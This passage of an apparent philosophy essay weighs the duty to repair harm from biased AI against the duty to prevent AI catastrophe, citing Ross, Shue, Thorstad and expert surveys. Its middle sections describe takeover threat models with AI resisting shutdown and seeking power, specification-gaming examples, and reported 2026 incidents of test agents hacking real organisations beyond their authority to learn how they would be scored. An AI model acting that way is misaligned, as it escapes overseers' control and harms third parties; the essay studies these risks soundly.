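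Ross thinks the duty not to injure others is "more binding" than beneficence. In general, nobody should kill one person to keep another alive, or steal from one person to give alms to another. Someone who can't afford both should pay his debts before giving to charity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) adds that he gave reparation a similar priority, so that only a substantial gain could justify neglecting it. Ross reserves the word "justice" for distributing happiness according to merit, and would probably have classed the claimants' case under other duties. But he ranks the duties to stop an injury and to repair it above beneficence, which is what the defender of premise 4 wants.

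Ross's main argument uses a numerical example. Suppose that keeping a promise to A would produce 1,000 units of good for A, while breaking it would produce 1,001 units for B, to whom nobody has promised anything. Ross thinks one should keep the promise. A utilitarian can agree by arguing that broken promises damage trust. If keeping the promise adds x units of good by strengthening trust, and breaking it removes y units by weakening trust, the totals become 1,000 + x for keeping it and 1,001 − y for breaking it.

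Ross replies by raising the good done for B to 1,000 + x + y + z, where z is some small amount. After subtracting the damage to trust, breaking the promise produces 1,000 + x + z, which is z more than keeping it does. The utilitarian must say that one should break the promise, however small z is, and Ross thinks hardly anyone regards promises that way. He also imagines two men dying alone together. If one breaks a promise to the other, it can't affect anyone else's trust, yet the promise still seems to bind him.

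The same reasoning applies to repair. Suppose the benefits office could either refund €1 million to people it falsely accused or spend the money on a health programme that would do slightly more good, even after allowing for lost public trust. On Ross's view it should pay the refund, because of what it did to those people. This priority for justice is limited, since Ross says benevolence comes first when the good is very great and the promise comparatively trivial. He gives no figure for "very great", and thinks anyone who acts on such a judgement takes "a moral risk".

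If exposing people to danger counts as injuring them, Ross's ranking, like Gert's rules against harm, applies to the people a developer endangers. The victims of bias then have no automatic advantage over the people endangered.

### Enforcement

Some philosophers think duties of justice come first because other people may enforce them. The best defence of this idea is that force needs a strong justification, and Gilabert argues that rights provide one. On this view, the permission to use force shows how much the duty matters.

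Barrett replies that people may also enforce beneficence when enough is at stake. He quotes Allen Buchanan's *Justice and Charity* (1987), which considers collective goods such as clean air and national defence. People may fail to provide these voluntarily because they hope to benefit from others' efforts or fear that nobody else will contribute. Buchanan thinks the state may then force everyone to contribute, whether or not anyone has a right to the good. Gilabert suspects that people do have a right to clean air, but he accepts the general point and suggests public funding for opera houses as a better example.

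Reducing catastrophic risk is a collective action problem of the kind Buchanan describes. All developers might be safer if they all took expensive precautions, but a developer that took them alone could lose customers to its rivals. A government could reasonably compel all of them to take precautions without first settling whether anyone has a right to be safer. So the fact that claimants can enforce their refunds in court does not by itself give their claims priority.

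Jessica Flanigan objects that force is legitimate only for stopping interference, not for making people help. Her evidence is that someone who forces an unwilling passer-by into a pond to save a drowning child seems to owe him his dry-cleaning bill. Christian Barry and Emily McTernan answer that if the passer-by knew about the child and refused to help, he made the rescue harder for others and may owe them something. According to Barrett, even Flanigan accepts that one ought to force him when a life is at stake, so the dispute about the bill doesn't change what one should do. There are also duties of justice that perhaps nobody should enforce, such as the duty to share out presents fairly among a group of children.

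The political theorist David Miller allows that people may have enforceable duties of humanity in extreme emergencies, but thinks these are rare exceptions. His view is plausible, but accepting it means giving up the claim that justice comes first as a matter of principle.

### Ownership

Another defence is that justice determines who owns what, while beneficence concerns what people do with their own property. If the benefits office holds €1 million that belongs to the claimants, it can't be generous with that money. Justice then comes first logically, and the two duties never really conflict. Gilabert accepts a version of this view.

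Barrett imagines hacking into a billionaire's bank account, taking money that would have gone on a yacht, and giving it to effective charities. The theft may be unjust, and even wrong all things considered, but it would be odd to deny that the gift is beneficent when it makes so many people better off. Defining beneficence so that it can't involve other people's property only hides the conflict between justice and beneficence. Gilabert himself warns against settling disputes about justice by definition, and Barrett thinks the same should apply to disputes about beneficence.

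The office has no right to money that it took on a false accusation, and this is a strong reason to return it. But critics of biased AI also want things like an inspector's working hours or a foundation's research budget, and the same reason does not apply to these because they do not belong to the claimants before anyone decides how to use them.

The ownership argument also depends on a theory of who is entitled to what. Gilabert uses the same idea to defend taxing rich people such as Warren Buffett, arguing that destitute children are entitled to part of the rich's pre-tax income. If people are entitled to protection from catastrophe, part of the public budget is already theirs. Barrett describes a harder case, in which a government can either pay reparations to citizens who inherited claims from their wronged ancestors, or fund institutions that would do vastly more good for people without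 such claims. He leaves open what the government should do, and insists only that nobody can settle the question by saying that the money was never the government's to be generous with. Algorithmic reparation for past exclusion from mortgages would raise the same difficulty.

### The drowning child and the billionaire

Ross reads Kant as holding that perfect duties, such as keeping promises and paying debts, never give way to imperfect ones, such as relieving distress. This makes some sense, because if beneficence leaves people free to choose when to help, they can keep a promise today and help someone tomorrow, and so fulfil both duties.

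Suppose a man has promised to meet a friend at noon. On his way he finds a child drowning in a shallow pond, as in the philosopher Peter Singer's famous example. If he stops, he will miss the appointment. He has a perfect duty to keep his promise and, on the usual classification, an imperfect duty to help people in need. Almost everyone thinks he should save the child, who will drown without immediate help.

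A defender can reply that the emergency creates a perfect duty to this particular child, perhaps because the child has a right to rescue. This keeps the principle that perfect duties take priority. But rescuing a drowning stranger is the standard example of beneficence, so if it is a perfect duty, the defender can no longer explain why justice comes first by saying that its duties are perfect and those of beneficence are not.

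This reply is harder to make in Barrett's second case. On the way to the same appointment, the man meets an eccentric billionaire who will give a million dollars to effective charities if he stops to chat. Nobody in particular has a right to the donation, and the man wrongs no identifiable person by walking on. Barrett thinks the man should stop. Barrett cites a cost of about $4,500 to save the life of someone in extreme poverty, so the donation could save more than 220 people. Readers who disagree can imagine a more trivial appointment or a larger donation. If the man should stop in any of these versions, perfect duties do not always outweigh imperfect ones.

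Barrett takes the explanation from Robert Goodin's *Duties of Charity, Duties of Justice* (2017), which separates the form of a duty from its strength. Form includes whether the duty is perfect and whether anyone in particular can claim its performance, while strength is how stringent the duty is. A promise to return a library book by Friday is fully binding, but a minor emergency is enough to excuse a delay. The duty to help people in need leaves a great deal of choice, yet it is sometimes much more important than returning the book.

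Public institutions, and not only individuals, have reason to pursue beneficence as well as justice, because a government is often a better agent of beneficence than a private person. Goodin points out that people who give separately may help some of the needy twice and others not at all, and Buchanan notes that a duty with so much latitude makes it easy to find excuses and postpone acting. Taxes and public agencies can solve both problems.

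Barrett's two cases are less useful as a guide to AI policy, because in both the good is nearly certain and the broken promise is minor. The families in the Dutch benefits scandal lost much more than an appointment, and nobody can guarantee that a given safety inspection will prevent anything. Under one influential test, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people must help only if their action is likely to prevent the loss and would not significantly burden them. A man who can pull someone out of a shallow pond easily meets both conditions, but a regulator who might slightly reduce a small risk does not clearly meet them. Barrett's cases show that perfect duties do not automatically take priority, but they leave open which duty is stronger when an injustice is grave and the benefit uncertain.

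### Rights

The defender may say that the claimants come first because they have rights, but having a right doesn't guarantee coming first. The friend waiting at noon also has a right, which gives her grounds for complaint and entitles her to an answer. Goodin thinks it is a perfectly adequate answer to show that something morally more important was at stake.

Robert Nozick thought of rights as "side constraints", which limit what anyone may do even in pursuit of a good end. He left open whether rights give way to prevent a catastrophe, and Barrett thinks any sane theory must say they do. Barrett also argues that most of what people call justice does not work like a constraint. Political philosophers and activists often use the word to mean a fair distribution of opportunities, or social relations free of domination and discrimination. Barrett sees no reason why a society should always refuse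 a large gain in welfare that would make social relations slightly less equal.

If he is right, premise 4 is much stronger for some cases of AI bias than for others. An official who takes money from an honest woman on a false accusation does something he has no right to do to her, which fits Nozick's view well. A modest gap in the rate at which a hiring tool recommends men and women looks more like an unfair distribution. Hellman and Moreau would object that demeaning people, or denying them equal standing, is a serious wrong even if the material loss is small. That may well be true, but many serious wrongs can still be outweighed when enough is at stake. A constraint also forbids actions, so it supports switching off a biased model more directly than spending money and staff time on repairing it.

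### Where justice ends and beneficence begins

Philosophers also disagree about which duties are duties of justice and which are duties of beneficence. Barrett treats saving the drowning child as a standard example of beneficence. Fabre (2002), in *Good samaritanism*, argues that rescue is a matter of justice. Melkevik, a defender of classical liberalism, thinks that one should obviously save the child but denies that this implies there should be a duty to rescue. In *Social Samaritan justice*, the political theorist Laura Valentini holds that helping needy fellow citizens is an enforceable demand of justice, unless they have been reckless, whereas helping people in another independent political community is always beneficence. On that view, a government's aid to its own flood victims would be a matter of justice and its aid to a neighbouring country's victims would be beneficence, even if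 both groups had lost the same things.

Kelleher (2014), in *Beneficence, Justice, and Health Care*, goes further and argues that a principle of beneficence can itself ground rights. He starts from the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's distinction between general beneficence, which extends to everyone, and specific beneficence, which people owe within special relationships. Kelleher thinks only specific beneficence gives anyone a claim. A child, for example, has a claim on her parents' care. If astronomers discovered a billion intelligent creatures on Venus, people on Earth might have good reasons to help them, but the creatures would have no claim to that help.

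Buchanan allowed that soldiers wounded in combat have a special right to health care. Kelleher extends this right to every soldier, since all of them stand ready to risk their lives for society, and then asks whether every citizen has a similar right. He draws on Ronald Dworkin and Richard Miller, who argue that a government owes equal concern to the people whose loyalty it expects. In Dworkin's example, a family fails to show equal concern for its members when it buys the house with the most total bedroom space, knowing that the youngest child will get a dark and tiny room. Kelleher argues by the same reasoning that a society must promote the health of each of its members, and that they can claim this as a right. He counts this as a duty of justice, even though it consists entirely of doing people good, because he follows Mill's view that justice covers what an individual can claim.

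A similar argument might give citizens a claim on their government to protect them from an AI catastrophe, though it would not obviously give them a claim on a foundation in another country. If the drowning child comes before the appointment because rescue is really a duty of justice, then preventing a catastrophe may be a duty of justice too. Each weighty duty that a defender of the argument reclassifies as one of justice makes premise 4 easier to defend but premise 3 harder.

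### What the defender can keep

Even without automatic priority, the claimants have standing to complain, which people who would merely benefit from someone's generosity lack. The government therefore owes them an explanation that they could reasonably accept. A minister who says the government preferred to spend the money on AI safety also has to show that AI safety was more important, that the money really went there, and that the government could not have found it somewhere less harmful.

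The duty also keeps some force when another duty outweighs it. Ross says that someone who rightly breaks a promise in order to relieve distress still recognises a prima facie duty to keep it. Gilabert similarly thinks that if enforcing a duty of justice would be too burdensome, the reason behind it persists, and people may have to find another way to honour it. In one of his examples, a man can get a mortally wounded person to hospital only by taking someone else's car. He may take it, but it seems clear that he should return it and pay for any damage. So a government that sends its only inspectors to the AI developer has at most a reason to delay repair. It still owes the claimants their money, and it should also compensate them for the longer wait.

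Finally, a wrongdoer may not make up for a wrong by doing good to other people, because the claim belongs to the person wronged. A company that runs a biased hiring tool can't make up for what it did to rejected applicants by donating to safety research, even if the donation does more good than the tool does harm. This is consistent with the case of the drowning child, because the man could save the child only by missing his appointment. If he had missed it out of laziness and then given money to a lifeguards' charity, his friend would still have a complaint. Most biased systems are like this second case. The benefits office doesn't make a catastrophe less likely by leaving its model switched on, so the importance of preventing one is no excuse. But the rule also applies to the developer. If it wrongs people by exposing them to a risk of catastrophe, it can't make up for that by curing diseases.

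### Always or typically

The claim that justice always outweighs beneficence is false if saving the drowning child is beneficence. Many philosophers make the weaker claim that justice typically outweighs it, but Barrett doubts even that. He points out that nearly 700 million people lived in extreme poverty in 2017, and that the US government will spend about $10 million to save one American life, more than 2,000 times the cost of saving a life in a poor country. He also discusses the risk of human extinction and the roughly nine billion chickens that Americans slaughter each year, nearly all from factory farms. If so much is at stake for beneficence in so many areas of policy, conflicts in which it matters more than justice may be common.

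A defender can answer that some of these are injustices too. Thomas Pogge, for example, argues that rich countries help to cause global poverty. Barrett replies that governments have strong reason to act either way. His examples show that large benefits can outweigh some injustices, but they do not undermine Ross's narrower claim that justice counts for more when the amounts of good at stake are similar. That claim seems the most defensible form of premise 4.

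The conclusion that fixing biased AI comes first follows directly only if justice always takes priority. On any weaker reading of premise 4, where justice only has extra weight, the defender must also argue that reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe is not a large enough good to overcome that weight. This depends on how likely the catastrophe is, a question the appeal to justice was supposed to make less important.

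## Is AI catastrophe too speculative to create a strict duty?

In Premise 3, the claim that AI catastrophe is "speculative" can mean that a catastrophe is improbable, that nobody can measure its probability because AI has never caused one, or that the prediction depends on a disputed theory of how the harm would come about. These objections don't all weaken a duty to the same degree.

A low probability of harm can weaken the duty to prevent it. A factory owner who learns that a boiler has a one in ten chance of exploding this year must do more about it than if the chance were one in ten million. It is harder to say how far the size of a loss can make up for its low probability, and that question belongs with the comparison between the two duties.

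The lack of a track record is a much weaker excuse. When the benefits office switches on its fraud model, the model has never falsely accused anyone, but the office should still have tested it. If people only had to guard against kinds of harm that had already happened, nobody would have to prevent the first accident of a new kind.

It is harder to judge whether a risk that depends on a disputed theory can create a strict duty. Anyone can invent a story in which some ordinary activity destroys the world, and nobody could act on all such stories. But people with money at stake can prolong a dispute for years, as tobacco companies did over smoking. Critics and defenders both need a way to tell when a theory of harm is good enough to act on.

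### Shue's test

The philosopher Henry Shue developed such a test for climate change. In *Uncertainty as the Reason for Action* (2015) he argues that people must act promptly, even without a precise probability, if three conditions hold:

1. The possible losses are massive.
2. Their likelihood passes a threshold.
3. Preventing them does not cost too much.

Shue sets a qualitative threshold, which he calls the "anti-paranoia requirement". People must understand well the mechanism that would cause the losses, and they must be able to see the conditions for that mechanism accumulating. Shue's *Deadly Delays, Saving Opportunities* gives the example of all the oxygen on earth bursting into flame. This would be a disaster, but nobody has to prevent it because nobody knows of any way it could happen. Climate change meets the requirement because scientists know how carbon dioxide traps heat and can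 measure how much of it is building up in the atmosphere.

He argues that a disaster whose probability nobody can calculate may still be likely. If the losses would be intolerable, people should therefore make them as unlikely as they can, until further precautions become too expensive or compelling evidence shows that the probability was low all along.

Shue doesn't want to wait for certainty because the last chance to prevent a catastrophe can pass before most people know there is one, as happened with the West Antarctic ice sheet. In *Deadly Delays* he set the ice sheet's collapse aside, partly to avoid sounding alarmist, and a 2007 scientific assessment had judged collapse unlikely this century. In 2014 researchers reported that the collapse had already become irreversible, although it would probably take two or three centuries.

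Shue's conditions are jointly sufficient for a duty to act, but he doesn't claim they are necessary, so a danger that fails one of them may still call for some precautions. He also says his principle doesn't rest on a specific principle of justice. A danger that meets his conditions could therefore create a strict duty even if it remains an open question whether any particular person can demand that the duty be fulfilled.

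### Two routes to catastrophe

AI catastrophe meets the first condition by definition. Whether it passes the threshold depends on how it would happen. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) separates accidents and deliberate misuse from cases in which an AI system pursues goals that conflict with human interests.

The main worry about misuse is that AI could help people make biological or chemical weapons. Pathogens and nerve agents already kill people, and a lack of expertise is one of the things that keeps most would-be attackers from using them. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers got a system designed to find medicines to propose thousands of possible chemical warfare agents, some potentially deadlier than any known. Someone would still have to make and spread these substances, and it is uncertain how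 much AI helps with that, but the uncertainty is about the size of an effect that people broadly understand.

The takeover route requires more steps. In Swoboda and colleagues' version, people find it hard to specify exactly what they want an AI system to do, so it ends up with goals they did not intend. Whatever those goals are, the system will find it useful to stay switched on and acquire resources. It may also improve its own abilities until they far exceed those of humans. When people notice a problem and try to correct the system or shut it down, it resists, and by then it can outwit them. No step is obviously impossible, but critics have challenged most of them.

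### Would an AI system seek power?

Instrumental convergence is the claim that almost any goal gives an AI system a reason to gain power. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that its defenders have not established a version strong enough to predict catastrophe. He accepts that power would help an agent achieve many different goals. But it doesn't follow that the agent will pursue power, because agents usually care about more than one thing. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To predict a catastrophe, defenders must show not only that AI agents would pursue power, but that many would do so to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

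One argument for this stronger claim is that developers will fail to give AI systems the right goals. There are many small examples. Researchers trained a system to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's top, so it learned to stand the block on end and then let it fall. Another system, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad agrees that such errors will occur and that some will go undetected, but he says no known example comes close to a system that would sacrifice humanity for its goal. Many of the known examples also involve very simple systems.

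Thorstad thinks modern language models are less prone to pursue a goal in harmful ways because they understand moral instructions. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system that, when told to cure cancer as fast as possible, gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and it refused for the right reasons. This is weak evidence because it shows only that a chatbot can explain what is wrong with the plan. An agent that works towards a goal for days might still act badly.

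Other researchers have tried to prove mathematically that power-seeking is the norm. The best-known result comes from Alexander Turner and colleagues' *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In a simplified example, an agent can either shut down or stay on, and if it stays on it can settle in state A or state B. If the rewards 1, 2 and 3 are randomly assigned to shutdown, A and B, shutdown gets the highest reward in two of the six possible assignments. In the other four, the agent does better by staying on. Most possible sets of rewards favour staying on because it leaves more options open.

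Thorstad replies that we can't tell which goals an agent will have by counting the possible ones. A man who helps an old lady across the street could have wanted to rob, blackmail or murder her instead. There are more ways to harm her than to help her, but he is kind because of the values his upbringing gave him, not by luck. An AI's training will similarly make some goals much more likely than others.

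He also shows that the count depends on how one describes the options. If we replace the shutdown state in the example with three linked states in which the agent only counts sheep, there are five places to settle, and the best is a sheep-counting state in three-fifths of the possible assignments. By the same reasoning, most agents will choose to count sheep forever. Turner's defenders could answer that a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as equivalent to shutdown, but that would mean the number of options was never a good guide to what agents want.

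This is a strong objection to the theorem as a prediction of catastrophe. It is less decisive against the informal worry about training, because nobody can yet reliably check what goals training has produced. Thorstad concludes only that the leading arguments fail to establish the strong claim. That removes a reason to think takeover is likely, but it doesn't show that takeover is unlikely. The objection also doesn't apply to misuse, such as a terrorist using AI to try to kill millions of people, because that risk doesn't depend on instrumental convergence.

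### Could people stop it in time?

Swoboda and colleagues also examine the argument that AI can threaten humanity only through human failings such as carelessness, malice or bad regulation. On this view, society already has good reasons to reduce these failings, so it has little need to spend much on studying AI takeover. They reply that one may have to study the worst scenarios to learn which failings matter most. They add that the argument becomes trivial if every disaster involving technology counts as a human failing. Anyone who accepts the argument also concedes that human recklessness with AI could be very dangerous, and so has a reason to support precautions against misuse.

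The other argument is that people will pass several checkpoints before a superintelligent system, one far more capable than people in virtually every field, could destroy humanity. They would have to decide to build the system, let it run the economy without them, and give it access to weapons, and they could also switch it off. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about an all-powerful malevolent computer was "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the later checkpoints would work, because a system much better than people at planning and persuasion might get round them. They think the checkpoints before such a system exists are more promising.

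The checkpoints argument relies on people intervening, so it is closer to a proposal about when they should intervene than a demonstration that they have no duty to prevent a catastrophe. Shue similarly recommends that when scientists don't know every set of conditions that could trigger a disaster, people block a condition that seems necessary in all of them. In climate policy, that condition is the rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide. For AI takeover, it would be the development of systems able to overpower human control, although much less capable systems might be enough for misuse.

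### Are the conditions accumulating?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by more than 30 countries, concluded in February 2026 that current systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control permanently but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. Experts disagreed widely about how likely such an escape was. The report also noted that several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

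Developers' own classifications support the same conclusion. In September 2026 OpenAI rated its GPT-6 Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its risk framework, and restricted access to the model's full abilities in that field. The 2025 version of the framework counted thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, as severe harm, which is far short of a threat to most of humanity. Anthropic judged in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, though it said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. These classifications describe what a model can do, and a company has commercial reasons both to play down its model's dangers and to advertise its power.

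The clearest new evidence comes from incidents in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that, during security tests, their AI agents had broken into the computer systems of real organisations that nobody had authorised them to attack. In OpenAI's case, hundreds of agents took part, and the victim announced the attack before OpenAI had worked out that its agents were probably responsible. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test would score them.

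The incidents are evidence against part of Thorstad's case. The agents went far beyond their authority to complete an assigned task, so a model's ability to explain why something is wrong does not guarantee that it won't do it. The incidents also weaken the checkpoints argument, since the barriers meant to contain the agents failed and the developer was slow to notice.

But people eventually noticed and intervened, and OpenAI later paused some of its training. Nothing suggests that the agents aimed to gain lasting power over anyone. Breaking into a company for the narrow aim of finding out how a test works falls far short of disempowering humanity. Thorstad's demand for evidence about the degree of power-seeking therefore still stands.

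Under Shue's test, the mechanism by which misuse could cause catastrophe is fairly well understood and its conditions are accumulating, though it remains open whether misuse would kill millions or a large part of humanity. Takeover is a weaker case. Some of its conditions are appearing, including greater autonomy and failures of containment, but its mechanism is not well understood in Shue's sense. Climate scientists can draw on theory, measurements, computer models and a geological record of earlier collapses, whereas AI researchers have a contested theory and small-scale examples. Shue's test therefore doesn't establish a strict duty to make nearly any reasonable sacrifice to prevent takeover. But a partly understood danger whose conditions are accumulating is still a good reason to investigate and to take precautions that require little sacrifice.

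### What experts estimate

Surveys of experts don't show that the probability of AI catastrophe is high, but they also don't support a critic who accepts Shue's reasoning and says the probability is known to be tiny. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is especially useful here because it covers both biased AI and catastrophic dangers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for a Delphi study that ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. Participants answered anonymously, saw one another's ratings and reasons, and could then revise their answers.

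For each of 24 risks, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this once on the assumption that governments and organisations added no new AI safeguards, and again assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective ones. These are the average probabilities they gave to catastrophic harm:

| Risk | No new safeguards | Pragmatic safeguards |
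|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | about 17% | 9% |
| Unfair discrimination | at least 5% | at least 5% |

The figures for discrimination are minimums, because Saeri and colleagues report that all 24 risks stayed at 5% or more even with safeguards. Discrimination was not among the five most severe risks. Without new safeguards, one expert gave it a 70% chance of "substantial" harm and a 30% chance of "severe" harm, which leaves no chance of catastrophe. This fits the Dutch benefits scandal and Robodebt, which did grave harm without threatening society as a whole. The money that Robodebt wrongly collected would alone put it in the study's "severe" band for financial loss, the second highest.

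The study's figures depend heavily on its definition of catastrophe, which included more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion or, for discrimination, systemic oppression at a global scale. A cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would count. Saeri and colleagues compare their results with earlier forecasting tournaments, where forecasts ranged from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, far below the table's figures. One of those tournaments set the threshold at 800 million deaths. The stricter definition probably explains much of the gap, though the forecasters also differed.

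Saeri and colleagues warn that their participants were specialists in AI risk with no record as forecasters, and that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled generalist forecasters do. People worried about AI may also have been more likely to take part. Participants rated only the fields they claimed to know, so the people who assessed discrimination (100 claimed expertise) were not exactly those who assessed weapons (84). This makes the estimates less comparable than they look in the table. Adding them together also would not give the chance of at least one catastrophe, because the risks overlap.

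Surveys about extinction itself give lower but still worrying numbers. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3%, while the median "superforecaster" (someone with an excellent record on other questions) put it at about 0.4%. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power.

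A different group in the same survey was asked the chance that this would happen because people could not control AI. Their median was 10%, higher than the median for the broader question, even though the narrower event cannot be more likely. This suggests that the estimates are rough impressions that depend heavily on wording. They can't establish a 5% risk, but they also are not the compelling evidence of a low probability that, on Shue's view, would let people stop taking precautions.

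### What prevention may cost

Shue's remaining condition is that prevention must not cost too much, and he judges this in two ways. One is to compare the cost with the possible loss. A cost that would be excessive for preventing one extra hurricane a year might be reasonable for saving dozens of major cities from the sea. By this comparison, hardly any cost would be excessive for preventing a catastrophe that could kill most people.

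The other comparison is with competing demands on the same resources. Shue accepts that fighting climate change should not go ahead if it took the money needed to save the 18 million people who he says die of starvation each year, though he thinks the two need not compete. His concession gives the claimants an argument that doesn't depend on calling AI catastrophe speculative. If the government sends its only inspectors to the AI developer, families whose benefits the office wrongly stopped may lose their homes, and that could make the cost excessive.

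Shue also argues that unnecessary precautions against climate change would be a good kind of mistake, since cleaner energy would still benefit future people. This is less true of AI. A long halt to development could delay useful medicines, and if the danger proved unreal, the people who needed them would have suffered for nothing. Independent testing, better security and incident reporting cost much less and would be useful even if takeover were impossible, because they also protect against ordinary hacking and misuse.

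The Delphi results suggest that moderate measures could help. The experts estimated that pragmatic safeguards would cut the probability of catastrophe caused by dangerous capabilities from 21.5% to 12%. But Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures would work, and they left the safeguards vague, so the experts may have imagined different policies.

So far there is little evidence that concern about catastrophe has taken resources from work on bias. Swoboda and colleagues found the claim that it distracts from present harm largely unsupported, since attention to AI ethics had held steady or grown, but they accept that there could be some trade-offs. Where there is a trade-off, as with the government's inspectors, people harmed by biased AI can object to losing resources, but a developer can't use their needs as an excuse for not testing its own model.

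## Is preventing a catastrophe owed to anyone?

According to premise 3, nobody in particular can demand precautions against an AI catastrophe, even if one is likely enough to call for them. If a government could supervise a reckless developer and chooses not to, it may have only passed up a chance to do good, or it may have wronged the people it left exposed. Whether the developer wrongs them by creating the risk is a separate question.

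### People who would never be born

Barrett gives the clearest argument that preventing a catastrophe is a matter of beneficence. He discusses existential risks, which the philosopher Toby Ord defines as those that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. They include extinction, permanent collapse of civilisation, and permanent dystopia. His argument about extinction is as follows.

1. An injustice must be an injustice to someone, who could complain about it.
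2. If humanity dies out, the people who would have lived later never exist.
3. People who never exist cannot complain.
4. So failing to prevent extinction is not an injustice to them.
5. Most of what is bad about extinction is the loss of their lives.
6. So most of the reason to prevent extinction is a matter of beneficence.

Step 5 depends on how many people could live in the future. Barrett cites an estimate that, if humanity lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, the expected number of future people is 100 trillion, more than 10,000 times the number alive today. If present and future lives count equally, the deaths of everyone now living would make up less than 0.01% of the loss from human extinction.

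Some philosophers reject step 5. Jan Narveson held that morality favours making people happy but is neutral about creating happy people. Barrett replies with an argument from the philosopher John Broome about three worlds: one without Ada, one where she has a good life, and one where she has a wonderful life. Everyone else is equally well off in all three. If adding Ada makes a world neither better nor worse, then the world without her is exactly as good as each of the other two, so those two are equally good. But the world where her life is wonderful is better for her and worse for nobody. Narveson's defenders can reply that worlds with and without Ada are not comparable in value, though Barrett thinks this also has odd results.

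Narveson's view makes extinction look much less bad, which might appeal to critics who put bias first. But it also removes most of the badness that is a matter of beneficence, leaving mainly the harm to existing people, who can complain about it.

### People alive now

Barrett accepts that many extinction events would severely harm the last generation, and that this could make prevention a matter of justice. But he denies that justice accounts for the whole duty to prevent extinction. Humanity could die out without anyone being harmed, for example if everyone freely stopped having children. Some precautions would also do little for the last generation, such as a refuge that let a few thousand survivors rebuild after billions had died. These are good reasons to think beneficence requires things that justice doesn't, but they don't weaken the complaint of someone an AI catastrophe would kill.

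His other two points limit that complaint. He thinks justice plausibly requires only that society reduce the risks to a generation to "tolerable levels", and notes that most precautions reduce the risk of extinction only slightly.

Barrett doesn't say what level of risk is tolerable, but safety regulators have had to. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive considers members of the public living near something like a chemical plant. It treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year as intolerable and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two, the risk is tolerable only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable. In British law, that means taking further precautions until their cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

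The forecasts from the 2022 tournament can be roughly converted to the same scale. If we spread the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 evenly over the years, the results are:

| Group | Median probability by 2100 | Risk per person per year | Against the British limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | about 0.4% | about 1 in 20,000 | tolerable only if as low as reasonably practicable |
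| AI experts | about 3% | about 1 in 2,600 | nearly four times the upper limit |

On the experts' estimate, the risk is intolerable. The superforecasters' figure lies between the yearly risks of dying on Britain's roads and on America's. People put up with those risks, but in countries that require seat belts, driving tests and crash-tested cars. By the British standard, a risk of 1 in 20,000 is tolerable only once the practicable precautions have been taken, and the experts in the Delphi study thought pragmatic safeguards could still cut the probability of several AI catastrophes by almost half.

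The comparison is crude, because engineers can calculate the risk from a chemical plant far better than anyone can forecast AI. The risk from AI may also be concentrated in a few years, and the forecasts in the table leave out catastrophes that fall short of extinction. Regulators are also stricter about accidents that kill many people at once. The Health and Safety Executive regards an accident that kills 50 people as intolerable if its chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. If that limit tightened in proportion to the number of deaths, the chance of an accident that killed a million people would have to be below 1 in 100 million a year. The rule was not designed for accidents that large, but it is hard to find a standard in ordinary safety regulation under which the present risk from AI would be tolerable without further precautions.

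A better objection is that each person's risk falls only slightly, but even a small reduction has value. Suppose a programme of inspections cut everyone's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by 1 in 10,000. The US government will spend $10 million to save one life, which implicitly values that reduction at $1,000 per person. Barrett and Schmidt report Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley's argument that most measures to reduce existential risk are a high priority even if only people alive today count.

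But a claim to be protected from a small risk may lose to a claim to be saved from death. Curran explains how in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, using contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an action is right if no one could reasonably reject a principle allowing it. Under this theory, people may object only on their own behalf, and their objections can't be added together. In one of Curran's cases, a volcano has a 0.05% chance of killing all 10 million inhabitants of a city. The government can pay either for engineering works that would protect them or for treatment that would save Donald, a dying man in another city. The expected number of deaths from the volcano is 5,000, but each inhabitant can complain only of a 0.05% risk, while Donald can complain of near-certain death. The volcano will also kill either everyone or no one, so it isn't true that about 5,000 people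 will die if the government does nothing. Contractualism therefore seems to require saving Donald.

Curran admits that this is hard to accept, since governments seem morally obliged to deal with such dangers. She suggests that they should justify whole programmes of disaster prevention, not single projects. Eruptions and floods keep happening, so a long-running programme can be expected to save people whose complaints would be as strong as Donald's. She doubts that this works for the catastrophes that worry longtermists. A government could reply that AI belongs in a wider programme that also covers pandemics and attacks on infrastructure, some of which will almost certainly happen. In any case, her argument is about how strong the inhabitants' claims are. They still have claims, which is enough to contradict the "only" in premise 3.

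### People who will live in terrible conditions

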